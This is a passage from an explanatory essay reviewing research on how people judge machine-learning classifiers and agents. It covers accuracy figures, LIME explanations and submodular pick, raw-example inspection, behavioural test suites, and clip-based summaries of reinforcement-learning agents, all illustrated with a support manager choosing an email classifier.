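The manager's staff already sort the email by hand, so she could run the classifier alongside them for a few weeks, without acting on its answers, and compare those answers with theirs. The labels would cost almost nothing and would reflect the email her office currently receives. Her staff also make mistakes, so somebody would have to review the disagreements, and she would need to repeat the test when a new product or a new kind of complaint appeared. This is probably better evidence for her decision than any ten explanations, but she can't get it in ten minutes, and many buyers have no such labels.

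### How people use accuracy figures

An accuracy figure is easy to read, but it helps only if people give it the right weight. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports the best-known experiments on this. In it, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in 40 real speed dates wanted to see their date again. For each date, they made a guess, saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some read that the model's accuracy on earlier data was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and others got no figure. The researchers had built four models with those accuracies that made identical predictions on the 40 dates, so the statements were true and only the number differed between groups. After 20 dates, everyone learned that the model had been right 80% of the time so far.

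Yin and colleagues found that a model's stated accuracy affected how often people switched to its answer and how much they said they trusted it. The effect shrank once people had seen the model's record. In a follow-up in which the model got only 55% of the first 20 dates right, the stated accuracy had at most a very small effect afterwards. A ten-cent bonus for each correct answer made no significant difference, although the researchers warn that much higher stakes might.

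If a model gets 16 of 20 cases right, its accuracy score has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. A 90% score on the 500 people in the researchers' held-out data has a margin of less than 3. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) repeated the task with a confidence score beside each prediction. Stated and observed accuracy both had more influence than the confidence scores on whether people followed the model. Rechkemmer and Yin describe relying heavily on a few observed cases as potentially irrational.

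That criticism is fair if both figures describe the same kind of data. But the manager would watch the classifier on her own emails, while the supplier's figure comes from somebody else's. If it got 11 of her first 20 emails right, its true accuracy on her email would almost certainly be below 95%, however many examples the supplier had used. People who ignored the stated figure after seeing 55% accuracy were reacting sensibly if the stated figure was high.

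Lai and Tan's results are less encouraging. Their classifier detected fake hotel reviews with 87% accuracy. People who saw its answers without an accuracy figure were right 61.9% of the time, and those also told it was about 87% accurate were right 74.6% of the time. The figure helped, but both groups would have reached about 87% by following the classifier every time.

Lai and Tan then gave other groups false accuracy figures. People told that the classifier was 50% accurate followed it more than people given no figure. Half the reviews were fake, so a coin toss would have done as well, and people who believed the figure should have ignored the classifier. When the researchers added that 50% meant being correct "5 out of 10 times", the extra trust mostly disappeared. Although a count of right answers may not depend on persuasion, the way it is presented affects how much readers trust the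 model, and a number can make a model look respectable much as highlighted words can. The manager's supplier would do better to write "wrong on 13 of every 100 emails" than "87% accurate".

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, compared the effects of accuracy and explanations. They recruited 327 people, and 286 gave usable answers. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then saw the same tweets with a classifier's answers. The three classifiers were 97%, 76% and 3% accurate, the last because the researchers had trained it on reversed labels. Some participants saw the words that drove each answer highlighted, some saw random words highlighted, and some saw no highlighting. Participants weren't told how accurate their classifier was, so they had to judge from its answers. The table gives their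 average trust scores, where higher numbers mean more trust.

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The researchers conclude that accuracy matters more for trust than explanations do, but most of that difference comes from the classifier with 3% accuracy, which nobody would deploy. Trust differs by 0.1 to 0.5 points between the 97% and 76% classifiers, and changing the explanation moves it by up to 0.4 points. For the models a buyer is likely to consider, the two effects look similar in size.

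People's behaviour also differed from what they reported. When the 97% classifier made a mistake on a tweet that a participant had labelled correctly, participants with faithful explanations switched to the wrong answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those without explanations. These percentages are very uncertain because each group had roughly 30 people, with about one such mistake each. Ghassemi's talk described a similar gap among medical experts, who rated advice as less reliable if they believed it came from an AI, even though it influenced their decisions just as much.

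People are also poor at estimating a classifier's accuracy by watching it work. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (*How Accurate Does It Feel?*, 2023) asked 225 people to judge classifiers that sorted sentences by whether the writer wanted a laptop or a jacket. Three of the classifiers were 73% accurate but made their mistakes on different kinds of sentence. Participants thought a classifier less accurate if it failed on easy sentences, such as a request for lots of pockets and a hood, than if it failed on sentences that could describe either product. They even rated a perfect classifier lower when the sentences included ambiguous ones. Some of this is reasonable, because the "correct" label for an ambiguous sentence is partly arbitrary, and a classifier that misses obvious cases may be worse to use. These mistakes all count equally in a tally, so the manager would still want to know which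 emails the classifier gets wrong.

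## The case for looking at raw examples and predictions

The support manager could also read some emails and see where the classifier puts them. She wouldn't need anyone to label them first, because she can usually recognise an emergency herself. She would learn which emails the classifier gets wrong, which an accuracy figure doesn't show.

### What ten minutes of reading buys

Predictions take little computation. The classifier runs once per email, whereas LIME runs it thousands of times to explain a single prediction. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed nearly three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a large random forest, and about ten minutes to explain one by Google's Inception network. Computers are faster now, but LIME still needs as many runs.

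People looking at raw examples also don't have to trust an explanation method. The prediction beside an email is the classifier's actual output for that email, whereas LIME's word list only approximates the classifier's behavior.

Raw examples are also quick to read. In an experiment in *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2011), people judged about 55 newsgroup messages in ten minutes, or one every 11 seconds. Crowd workers in the LIME study spent twice as long on each explanation. The comparison is rough because those workers were also marking words, but the manager could probably get through about twice as many raw examples as explanations.

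Seeing more examples improves her chance of encountering a rare flaw. For the film-review classifier misled by the word "movie", 27 randomly chosen explanations would include a review containing the word at most 60% of the time, and 55 raw examples would do so at most 84% of the time. But the flaw would be harder to notice in a raw example. An explanation would probably list "movie" as a reason, while a raw example would show only a review and a prediction. The prediction would be right about half the time, and nothing would connect a wrong one to that word.

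Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* that, in practice, people often discover biases by simply inspecting a model's predictions. Their example is Twitter's image-cropping algorithm, which users found favoured white people over people of colour. However, Twitter had a huge number of users looking at its output, while the manager would be looking alone.

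### Choosing which predictions to check

If a classifier is 85% accurate, most randomly chosen predictions will be correct, and the manager will learn little from each. Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) compared ways of choosing examples the classifier was more likely to get wrong in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*. Research on spreadsheet users suggests that people will judge perhaps fewer than ten examples, so they tested small sets of 5 to 25.

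One method picks the least confident predictions, those whose chosen label has the lowest estimated probability. Another picks the inputs that differ most from the training examples. The last picks inputs that contain few of the 20 words most useful for telling the classes apart.

Groce and colleagues first tried these methods without human readers, on two types of classifier and three text collections: newsgroup posts, Reuters news stories and one Enron employee's email. All three methods found mistakes more often than random choice in each of the six combinations, and picking low-confidence predictions worked best in five. One Reuters classifier was wrong on only 3.5% of stories, but 63% of the predictions picked for low confidence were mistakes. Groce and colleagues think people left to themselves might pick the most typical examples of each class, but this usually worked no better than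 random choice and sometimes worked worse.

Picking the inputs the classifier is least confident about misses the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Those mistakes could matter a lot to the manager, since a classifier that relies on a spurious signal such as "Priya" may be very confident when that signal points to the wrong answer. Picking unusual inputs usually found more of these high-confidence mistakes than picking at random, but the advantage was statistically reliable at every confidence level in only three of the six combinations.

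Both articles report the experiment with people. Its 48 participants had studied no computer science beyond an introductory course. They checked a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into cars, motorcycles, computers and religion. It was 85% accurate, so about 30 messages in each batch of 200 were in the wrong category. Everyone worked for ten minutes with each of four versions of the software. Three versions highlighted messages worth checking, and the fourth let people choose which messages to check.

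| How the software chose messages to highlight | Average number of mistakes found, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Low confidence | 12.2 |
| Unlike the training messages | 10.3 |
| Few useful words | 10.0 |
| No highlighting | 6.5 |

People found nearly twice as many mistakes with the best version of the highlighting as with none, but they still missed more than half. The version that worked best on average didn't work best for every mistake. For example, the classifier labeled a short question about the "Mission Aviation Fellowship" as computers instead of religion, with high confidence. Of the people who had this message in their batch, 19 of 23 caught the mistake when the software highlighted messages with few useful words, compared with 9 of 24 when it highlighted low-confidence predictions.

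Kulesza and colleagues report that people assessed an average of 117 messages in ten minutes, but they judged only about 55 of these themselves, which is the more realistic figure for the manager's purposes. The software copied their judgements to about 62 similar messages with the same predicted topic. The copied approvals were right 92% of the time, but approving every message would have been right about 85% of the time. The copied disapprovals were right only 19% of the time, and disapproving every message would have been right about 15% of the time.

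She also needs a random sample to estimate how often the classifier fails, because highlighted examples may not be representative. If she reads the 20 emails the classifier is least confident about and finds 12 mistakes, it could still be right 95% of the time overall. The experiment measured how many mistakes people found, not whether they then made a better decision about relying on the classifier.

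Ribeiro and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people who read raw examples miss the defects of the newsgroups data, but Groce's article doesn't really support this. The participants marked topic labels as right or wrong and rated the software and their own success. The article doesn't report that anyone asked them what the classifier relied on or whether the data had defects, so it can't show that they failed to notice any.

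Ribeiro and colleagues have better evidence, which is that many researchers published classifiers for this dataset without realizing they wouldn't work elsewhere. Those researchers had good reason to care about defects in the data, though some may have looked at accuracy scores and never read the posts.

### Plain images compared with explanations

Sixt and colleagues tested directly whether explanations reveal more than examples with predictions. They generated pictures of two invented animals made of blocks, so that no participant would have prior knowledge of them. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved inward, and a Stretchy has that pair moved outward. When the leg position was ambiguous, colour was a useful clue, because Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue. Block shape was also related to the type of animal, but only when the legs already made the type clear. Background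 colour and posture were unrelated to the type.

They then trained a neural network, which was 96.7% accurate, and measured which attributes it used by changing them one at a time. Changing the leg position reversed its prediction 42% of the time, compared with 7% for colour and 4% for shape. Changing the background reversed 2.6% of predictions, but in no consistent direction.

Each of the 240 participants saw one of three displays, and all three contained the same number of images:

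- The baseline was a grid of 50 images, arranged in five columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy according to the network's output.
- Counterfactual explanations showed how an image would have to change for the network to change its answer. Each row took one animal and altered it step by step.
- Concept-based explanations showed groups of images with regions highlighted, where each group corresponded to a pattern of activity inside the network.

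After watching tutorial videos, participants said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network's decisions. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written reasons were copied and pasted or showed a serious misunderstanding, which left 192. The table gives the percentage who answered correctly.

| Attribute | Right answer | Image grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
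| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Relevant | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| Average | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

People using the concepts scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Many couldn't tell what a highlighted region meant. If the highlighting covered the whole animal, for example, the reason could have been its colour, shape or rotation.

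The overall difference between counterfactuals and the plain grid was small enough to be chance, but the two displays had different strengths. Counterfactuals were clearly better for colour, probably because they show the colour changing on one animal as the prediction changes. In the grid, colour only tended to differ between the two groups, and some people who saw blue animals in both concluded that colour couldn't matter.

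Counterfactuals did worse on the background because the altered images also changed it very slightly. In their written reasons, 21 people mentioned this change, and 12 of them decided the background was relevant. The manager could make a similar mistake by rejecting a good classifier because an explanation drew her attention to something harmless.

I expect the grid's advantage to be smaller for email. People can take in 50 small pictures almost at a glance, but the manager would need about nine minutes to read 50 emails. The researchers also named the five attributes, so nobody had to think of "background" unprompted. They didn't test anything like LIME, and they designed the pictures to be difficult for methods that highlight regions, since an animal's colour and shape occupy the same pixels. So the study shows that plain examples can compete with sophisticated explanations, but not how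 they compare with LIME's word lists.

Finding a flaw may not change the decision either. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

### Showing similar training examples

Another option is to show the reader training examples that resemble the input. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to judge whether an image classifier's predictions were right. Everyone saw the image, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap of the influential pixels, and others also saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

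On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, people who saw the training images were right 76.1% of the time. Those who saw heatmaps from GradCAM, a widely used method, were right 72.6% of the time, and those with no extra help 72.4%. People who saw a heatmap that ignored the classifier and highlighted the main object in the photograph were right 72.1% of the time, about the same as with GradCAM. This suggests that GradCAM's heatmaps gave people very little information about this classifier.

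When people had to judge dog breeds, those shown training images were less accurate (57.2%) than those with no extra help (61.7%). The classifier often confused breeds that look almost identical, so three photographs of the wrong breed could make a wrong answer look convincing. But the test was deliberately hard. Two thirds of the predictions were wrong, and half of the wrong ones came from images that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier. When they left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs, people with training images did best, at 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for automatically accepting every prediction above a confidence threshold.

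Nguyen and colleagues studied trust in single predictions, but the manager has to judge a whole model. She also may not be able to get the supplier's training emails. The similar images in the study were not quite raw data, because the researchers used the classifier's internal features to find them. Still, the results suggest that people often find real examples easier to use than heatmaps. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' finding that people judge classifiers mainly by their predictions, even when they have explanations.

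### Grouping mistakes and writing tests

Reading examples in no particular order wastes effort, so researchers have built tools to organise them. *ModelTracker* (Amershi, Chickering and colleagues, 2015) presents an interactive display that combines the usual performance statistics with the individual examples behind them, so developers can open a mistake directly. Practitioners used it often over six months. In a controlled experiment, participants preferred it to traditional tools, and their models performed no worse. This is good evidence that the tool is convenient, but not that it leads to better models.

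Developers can also group mistakes by what they have in common. For example, the manager might collect 20 misfiled emails, see that 15 mention refunds, and conclude that the classifier handles refund emails badly. She could be wrong, because the classifier may file hundreds of other refund emails correctly.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found this problem when people interpreted groups of images an algorithm had assembled to show where a model does badly. A description could match most of the images in a group even though the model didn't underperform on all images of that kind. Different people also formed different hypotheses from the same group. So the manager should treat "refunds" as a guess and check it on other refund emails before acting on it.

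For a behavioural test suite, the tester writes inputs designed to reveal mistakes instead of waiting for them to turn up. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) describe CheckList, a well-known method for this that the three inventors of LIME helped to create. They used it to run three types of test on commercial models that classify the sentiment of a text. The failure rates below are for Google's model in late 2019.

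| Type of test | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases with a known answer | "The food is not poor" should not count as negative | 54.2% |
| Changes that should make no difference | Replacing one place name with another | 20.8% |
| Changes that should have a known effect | Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make it more positive | 34.6% |

The tests that change an existing text don't need labels, because the tester only compares the model's output before and after the change.

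These tests can expose weaknesses that don't show up on ordinary examples. Two research models correctly classified at least 91% of real film-review sentences containing a negation but failed simple tests of negation. Real sentences often contain other clues to the right answer, so a model can do well on them without handling the negation properly.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues studied whether CheckList helps people find bugs. They gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. The six who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 significant bugs. Six others got a list of abilities to test, such as handling negation or the order of events, and found an average of 5.5. The last six got the list and software for generating many test sentences from a template, and found an average of 6.2. Most of the improvement came with the list.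 In a separate five-hour session, a Microsoft team found many new bugs in a commercial model that it had already tested extensively.

Passing such tests proves less than failing them. As Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues say of their simple fairness tests, a model that passes may still be unfair, just not unfair enough to fail them. The support manager could usefully test the classifier by swapping the people's names in a few hundred emails and seeing which predictions change. This would expose the classifier's reliance on "Priya" even if nobody had suspected that name in particular. But the test would take longer than ten minutes to set up, and somebody would have to think of testing names.

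### Bad reasons behind correct predictions

Defenders of explanations reply that a model can make a correct prediction for a bad reason, and that the raw example won't reveal it. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the patient ID leak would be extremely hard to spot from the data and predictions alone. I think they are right about that case. Even if the ID is printed beside each X-ray, a doctor has no reason to compare it with the diagnosis, because she knows that an ID number can't cause cancer.

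The same is true of the header word "Posting" in the newsgroups data. About 11 of 50 randomly chosen posts would contain it, so anyone who counted would see the link with atheism. But a reader has no reason to count that word rather than one of the hundreds of others. LIME narrows the search by putting the word in a short list.

The reply is weaker when the flaw is a visible background. A photograph has only a few obvious parts, including the background, which is probably why nearly half the students in the husky experiment suspected the snow without any explanations. But people can still miss a visible feature. In the grid that Sixt and colleagues used, only 59% of people recognised that the animals' colour mattered, because the pattern had many exceptions.

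The examples must also include cases where a good reason and a bad one would lead to different predictions. If every wolf shown stands on snow and no husky does, the predictions will look the same whether the classifier uses the animal or the snow, and reading more examples like these won't help. The husky experiment avoided this problem by including one wolf without snow and one husky on snow.

When the collected data contain no such exceptions, a tester can create them. She could paste a husky onto snow, delete the header from a post, or change a patient's ID, then run the classifier again. Each test is quick once someone suspects the snow, the header or the ID, and an explanation is one way to raise that suspicion.

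## Which explanations to show when only a few will be read

The support manager may have a thousand recent emails to try the classifier on, but she can read fewer than thirty explanations in ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues call choosing which ones to show her the pick step. Tools such as ModelTracker help users choose for themselves by browsing the raw data and predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues instead wanted an algorithm to choose based on the explanations, because two emails that look quite different can have nearly the same explanation.

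### How submodular pick works

The submodular pick procedure starts by running LIME on every candidate email. It puts the results in a table W, the explanation matrix, with a row for each email and a column for each word. The entry W_ij is the absolute value of word j's weight in the explanation of email i, or zero if the explanation doesn't list the word. A word therefore counts the same whether it pushes the classifier towards "urgent" or "routine".

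Each word then gets an importance score:

$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}}$$

Words that matter in many explanations score higher than words that matter in one, but the square root reduces the difference. If the weights are equal, a word that appears in 100 times as many explanations as another scores only ten times as high.

The coverage of a set V of explanations is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of them:

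$$c(V,W,I)=\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\exists\, i\in V: W_{ij}>0\bigr]\,I_j$$

A word that appears in three of the chosen explanations still counts only once, so repetition earns nothing.

The goal is to find the set of B explanations with the highest coverage. There are about 1.4 million billion ways to choose six emails from a thousand, and no known method finds the best set quickly in every case. Submodular pick instead chooses greedily, taking the explanation with the highest coverage, then the one that adds the most coverage, and so on until it has B. For six emails out of a thousand, this means calculating about 6,000 gains in coverage, which a computer does almost instantly.

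Producing the explanations takes much longer. At the 2016 speed of nearly three seconds each, a laptop would need most of an hour to produce a thousand, though the manager wouldn't have to be present.

The method also doesn't transfer directly to images. The word "refund" can appear in two emails, but a patch of one photograph has no exact counterpart in another, so it isn't obvious what to use as a column. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing patches by properties such as colour, and leave the details to future work.

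### An example with five emails

Suppose five emails each have a two-word explanation, and every weight is 1. The pattern follows a toy example in the LIME paper, but the words are invented.

| Email | Words in its explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Priya, refund |
| 2 | refund, late |
| 3 | refund, late |
| 4 | refund, late |
| 5 | password, locked |

"Refund" appears in four explanations, so its importance is √4, or 2. "Late" appears in three and scores 1.73. The other three words each appear once and score 1, so the total is 6.73.

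With B set to 2, the procedure first compares single explanations. Email 1 would cover 3, email 5 would cover 2, and emails 2, 3 and 4 would each cover 3.73. It takes email 2, the first of the three that tie. Emails 3 and 4 would then add nothing, email 1 would add 1 for "Priya", and email 5 would add 2. It therefore takes email 5, which brings the total coverage to 5.73 out of 6.73.

No other pair covers more. Two emails drawn at random would cover 4.76 on average, and the manager might get emails 2 and 3, which give her the same information.

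However, the only word left out is "Priya", the spurious signal in this office. Submodular pick therefore gives the manager a better overview of what the classifier uses but doesn't show its flaw, whereas a random pair would include email 1 two times in five.

### What the guarantee covers

The greedy choice isn't always the best one. If the explanations were {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, e} and {c, d, f}, again with equal weights, the procedure would start with the longest one and end with a coverage of 6.66. The two shorter ones together would reach 7.66.

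Ribeiro and colleagues cite a known result that a greedy set of B explanations always has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the coverage of the best set of that size. At any step, adding all B explanations from the best set would close the whole gap between the current coverage and the best coverage. At least one of them must therefore close at least 1/B of the gap, and the greedy step does at least as well. After B steps, at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e. The argument depends on submodularity, which means that an explanation never adds more coverage to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it.

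This compares the chosen set with the best set of B explanations, not with everything the classifier uses. Six explanations of six words each show at most 36 different words, and a text classifier may use thousands, so even the best six might leave most of the total importance uncovered.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to the reader's verdict. A word counts as covered once it appears in one chosen explanation, even with a tiny weight. If the manager sees "Priya" once and assumes she is a customer, the flaw counts as fully covered, but the manager may still accept the classifier.

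### How likely a random draw is to show a flaw

Random choice is the natural comparison, and its chances are easy to calculate. If a flaw shows in a share q of all explanations, the probability that at least one of B random explanations shows it is

$$1-(1-q)^B$$

The table shows this for three values of q. The first is roughly the value for the header word "Posting" in the newsgroups data, and the second is roughly the value for "movie" in the altered film reviews.

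| Share of explanations showing the flaw | 6 explanations | 10 explanations | 27 explanations | Number needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 77% | 92% | over 99% | 13 |
| 3.3% | 18% | 29% | 60% | 90 |
| 1% | 6% | 10% | 24% | 299 |

At 22 seconds each, the manager would need almost two hours to read 299 explanations. These chances are also somewhat optimistic, because 22% and 3.3% are the shares of texts that contain the word, and a six-word explanation of a text that contains "Posting" may not include it.

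Submodular pick doesn't necessarily make rare flaws more likely to be seen, because its importance scores favour common words. Suppose "refund" has a weight of 0.2 in 300 of the manager's thousand emails, and "Priya" has a weight of 0.54 in ten. Their importance scores are 7.7 and 2.3, so showing "refund" for the first time counts more than three times as much as showing "Priya", although "Priya" has a much larger effect on the emails that mention her. If enough other words outrank her name, the budget will run out before it appears. Running the procedure again won't help much, since it will choose roughly the same emails.

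Rare words are still shown when they occur together, as "password" and "locked" did in the example. But submodular pick beat random choice in tests where the flaws were common, both in Ribeiro and colleagues' simulation and in their experiments with people. Such tests may be fair for many purposes, because a common flaw usually does more damage, but they are less reassuring if the rare cases are the emergencies.

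The manager can improve her chances of seeing the flaw by sampling explanations from a smaller group of emails. Suppose the classifier marks 50 of the thousand emails as urgent, ten of them because of Priya's name. The flaw then appears in 1% of all explanations but 20% of those for urgent emails. Six random explanations from the urgent group would have about a 75% chance of including it, compared with 6% for six from the whole collection. She has to guess which group to sample, but the urgent emails are an obvious place to start.

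### Picked examples as training material

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested submodular pick on a different task. Participants had to learn to recognise fake hotel reviews themselves, using a classifier's explanations. In each lesson, they read a review, guessed whether it was fake, and then saw the answer, with the ten words most important to the classifier highlighted.

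The researchers chose the ten lessons at random, by submodular pick, or by their own rule based on spaced repetition. Under their rule, a word counts as covered only if it appears in two lessons at least three places apart, whereas submodular pick assumes that seeing a word a second time adds nothing. Other groups got written guidelines, guidelines combined with spaced lessons, or no training. Each of the 480 participants, 80 per group, then judged 20 new reviews without help.

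People with any kind of training got about 60% right, and Lai and colleagues found no significant difference between the kinds. Among the groups that saw only examples, only the group with randomly chosen lessons did significantly better than the untrained group. That doesn't show that random lessons are best, because differences of a few points could easily be chance in groups of this size. But a large advantage for submodular pick should have been visible here.

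The contrast with the newsgroups experiment, where picked explanations clearly helped, probably comes from the task. The newsgroups task required people to notice words that obviously didn't belong, while this one required them to remember and apply subtle patterns that made little sense to them. For example, "Chicago" suggests a fake review because people who never stayed at a hotel tend to name the city rather than particular places. Choosing better examples doesn't help much if people can't make sense of any of them, and in a smaller in-person study, all 12 participants who saw selected examples were confused about why the highlighted words pointed one way or the other.

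### Covering cases instead of words

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, changed what the greedy procedure tries to cover. An anchor is a rule that is sufficient for a prediction. As long as the rule holds, changing the rest of the input almost never changes the classifier's answer (at most 5% of the time in their experiments). For one film-review classifier, the presence of both "not" and "bad" was an anchor for "positive".

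A LIME explanation of the same sentence might give "not" a positive weight, and a reader could wrongly expect "not" to be positive elsewhere. An anchor makes clear where it applies, so we can count the cases it covers. The procedure then picks the anchors that together cover as many validation cases as possible.

The researchers tested this with simulated readers, who apply every rule exactly. For a model that predicted whether people released from prison would be arrested again, a single anchor covered 4.8% of the test cases on average, while ten picked anchors covered about 50%.

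The apparent tenfold gain comes from comparing one rule with ten. By the formula for random draws, ten random rules with an average coverage of 4.8% would cover at most about 39% of cases on average. Picking therefore helps, but by much less than a factor of ten.

The reader also knows which half of the cases is still unexplained, because no rule applies to them. This is an advantage over LIME. The rules can be easy to judge, too. One predicted a new arrest for unmarried black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

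How much ten rules can cover depends heavily on the model. An average anchor applied to 28.6% of cases for a simple model of bad loans, but to only 1.1% for a neural network that predicted new arrests. Rewarding rules for applying to many cases also favours common behaviour, just as rewarding common words does.

### Choosing moments from an agent's behaviour

Several of the experiments with people use agents, which are programs that take a series of actions, such as playing a game or steering a car. Nobody can watch every game an agent plays, so researchers look for a few clips that give a fair impression of the agent. The clips show what the agent does but not why, so they are more like raw examples than like LIME's word lists. But people have patience for only a few clips, just as they do for word lists.

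Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose the moments when the agent's decision matters most. They define the importance of a situation s as

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where Q(s,a) is the agent's own estimate of the future reward it will get after taking action a. If every action leads to about the same result, the importance is near zero. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, it is high when a ghost is close.

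The summary has five short clips around the most important moments in 50 games. People who saw these clips chose the better of two agents significantly more often than people who saw the first five clips or five random ones. A variant that avoids similar clips worked even better, which supports the idea that repetition wastes space when only a few clips can be shown.

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar definition but compares the best action with the average one. Huang and colleagues tested it on two programs for steering a car in a simulator, one trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. The two programs crashed at similar rates (once per 700 time steps and once per 640), but the less trained one failed in a few simple traffic situations.

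The researchers grouped each program's most critical situations into ten clusters and showed some participants the most critical one from each cluster. Other participants saw random situations or a one-minute drive. All 60 then said whether they would take over the steering in various situations. Only those who had seen critical situations chose to take over from the worse program significantly more often than from the better one. They also rated the worse program as less trustworthy, but that difference was not significant.

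An earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues shows that viewers tend not to notice what a set of examples leaves out. They made up sets of critical situations for the video game Pong, some with an error, and showed each of 72 people either one of the sets or only a win rate. Trust fell sharply when a situation showed the program making a wrong move, but trust ratings did not fall when the set lacked an important situation, which implied that the program hadn't learned to handle it. There was only weak evidence that people took over from the program more often in that case.

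Both methods rely on the agent's own estimates. If the agent hasn't learned that an empty-looking crossing is dangerous, it will rate the choice there as unimportant, and a clip of it won't appear. Viewers would have to notice that the clip is missing, and the Pong experiment suggests that most won't.

### Good moments, bad moments and ordinary ones

Showing only decisive moments can also give a one-sided impression of an agent. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) compared 11 ways of choosing clips of three agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds. The researchers analysed answers from 77 people, who judged where each agent spent its time, where it needed practice and how good it was.

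People misjudged the agents when they saw clips of only favourable or only unfavourable moments. After seeing only the worst moments, they tended to think all three agents were about equally bad. A mixture of frequent and rare situations gave a more accurate picture overall. But a half-minute summary with one clip of each of the six types led to poor judgements and the lowest confidence, probably because viewers couldn't tell what the assortment was meant to convey.

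None of the 11 methods revealed the main problem with one agent. The researchers had penalised it so heavily for falling into the river that it never learned to jump onto the logs. Viewers saw that it played badly but thought it needed practice everywhere. Its behaviour was so monotonous that no choice of clips could show viewers that the river was the main problem.

The benefit of HIGHLIGHTS also varies between tasks. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people what different agents prioritized, such as speed or staying in the right lane. HIGHLIGHTS beat random sampling among the 159 people who judged Pac-Man agents, but not among the 127 who judged highway-driving agents.

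In both tasks, people did better when each situation included a bar chart showing the kinds of reward the agent expected from its actions. So adding information to each example helped more reliably than choosing the examples more cleverly. Septon and colleagues caution that the charts may have suited the questions too well, since they show the agent's priorities almost directly.

### Showing where two models disagree

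Someone choosing between two models needs to know where they differ but doesn't need a full picture of either. Separate summaries may not show the differences. The same moments can be important for two good agents, and both can act the same way in them, so their highlights look alike.

Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, compare two agents by running one and checking at every step what the other would do. When the answers differ, they let the second agent act for a few steps and compare where the two end up. They show the five disagreements with the most unequal results, according to both agents' combined estimates.

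They tested this with 74 people and three Frogger agents whose average scores were about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. In all three pairings, people who saw disagreements picked the better agent significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips. The HIGHLIGHTS group had trouble even when one agent scored twice as much as the other. With only five clips to go on, some of them called the best agent indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs.

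In a second study, 45 people judged which of two highway drivers showed more of some trait, such as keeping its distance. The results were mixed. Disagreements did significantly better in one comparison, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips for one driver all happened to show it in the same lane.

This idea should work well for classifiers. If the manager had offers from two suppliers, she could run both classifiers on the same emails and read explanations only where their answers differ. In the LIME experiment, by contrast, submodular pick alternated between the two classifiers regardless of whether they disagreed. Comparing classifiers doesn't help a manager with only one offer, and if both suppliers trained on the same flawed emails, their classifiers may agree on the same mistakes.

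### Replacing the examples with a written summary

When people will read only a few examples, another option is to have a language model look at many and describe the pattern. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) converted 50 episodes of an agent's behaviour into text and asked GPT-4 Turbo, a model well behind today's best, to summarise the agent's strategy. The agents moved around small grids, for example to find a key and unlock a door.

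Of 192 people who compared the written summary with a HIGHLIGHTS video, 75.5% preferred the text. Some said they had to work out the pattern in the video themselves. But preference was again a poor guide to usefulness, since people given text and people given HIGHLIGHTS did about equally well when they had to match a summary to the right agent from three short videos.

With text, the reader also has to trust whoever wrote it. Admoni and colleagues asked six graduate students who work on such agents to write their own summaries and to check the model's. The model's summaries contained 81% of the points the students made, and the students accepted 82% of its points, with half credit for partial matches. In one summary, the model wrote that an agent frequently checked for walls, but none of the students who reviewed that summary thought this was true. Newer models would probably make fewer such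 mistakes. Still, someone who reads only the summary can't tell which points are wrong, while someone who watches a clip at least sees what the agent did.

### Reading one explanation from each group

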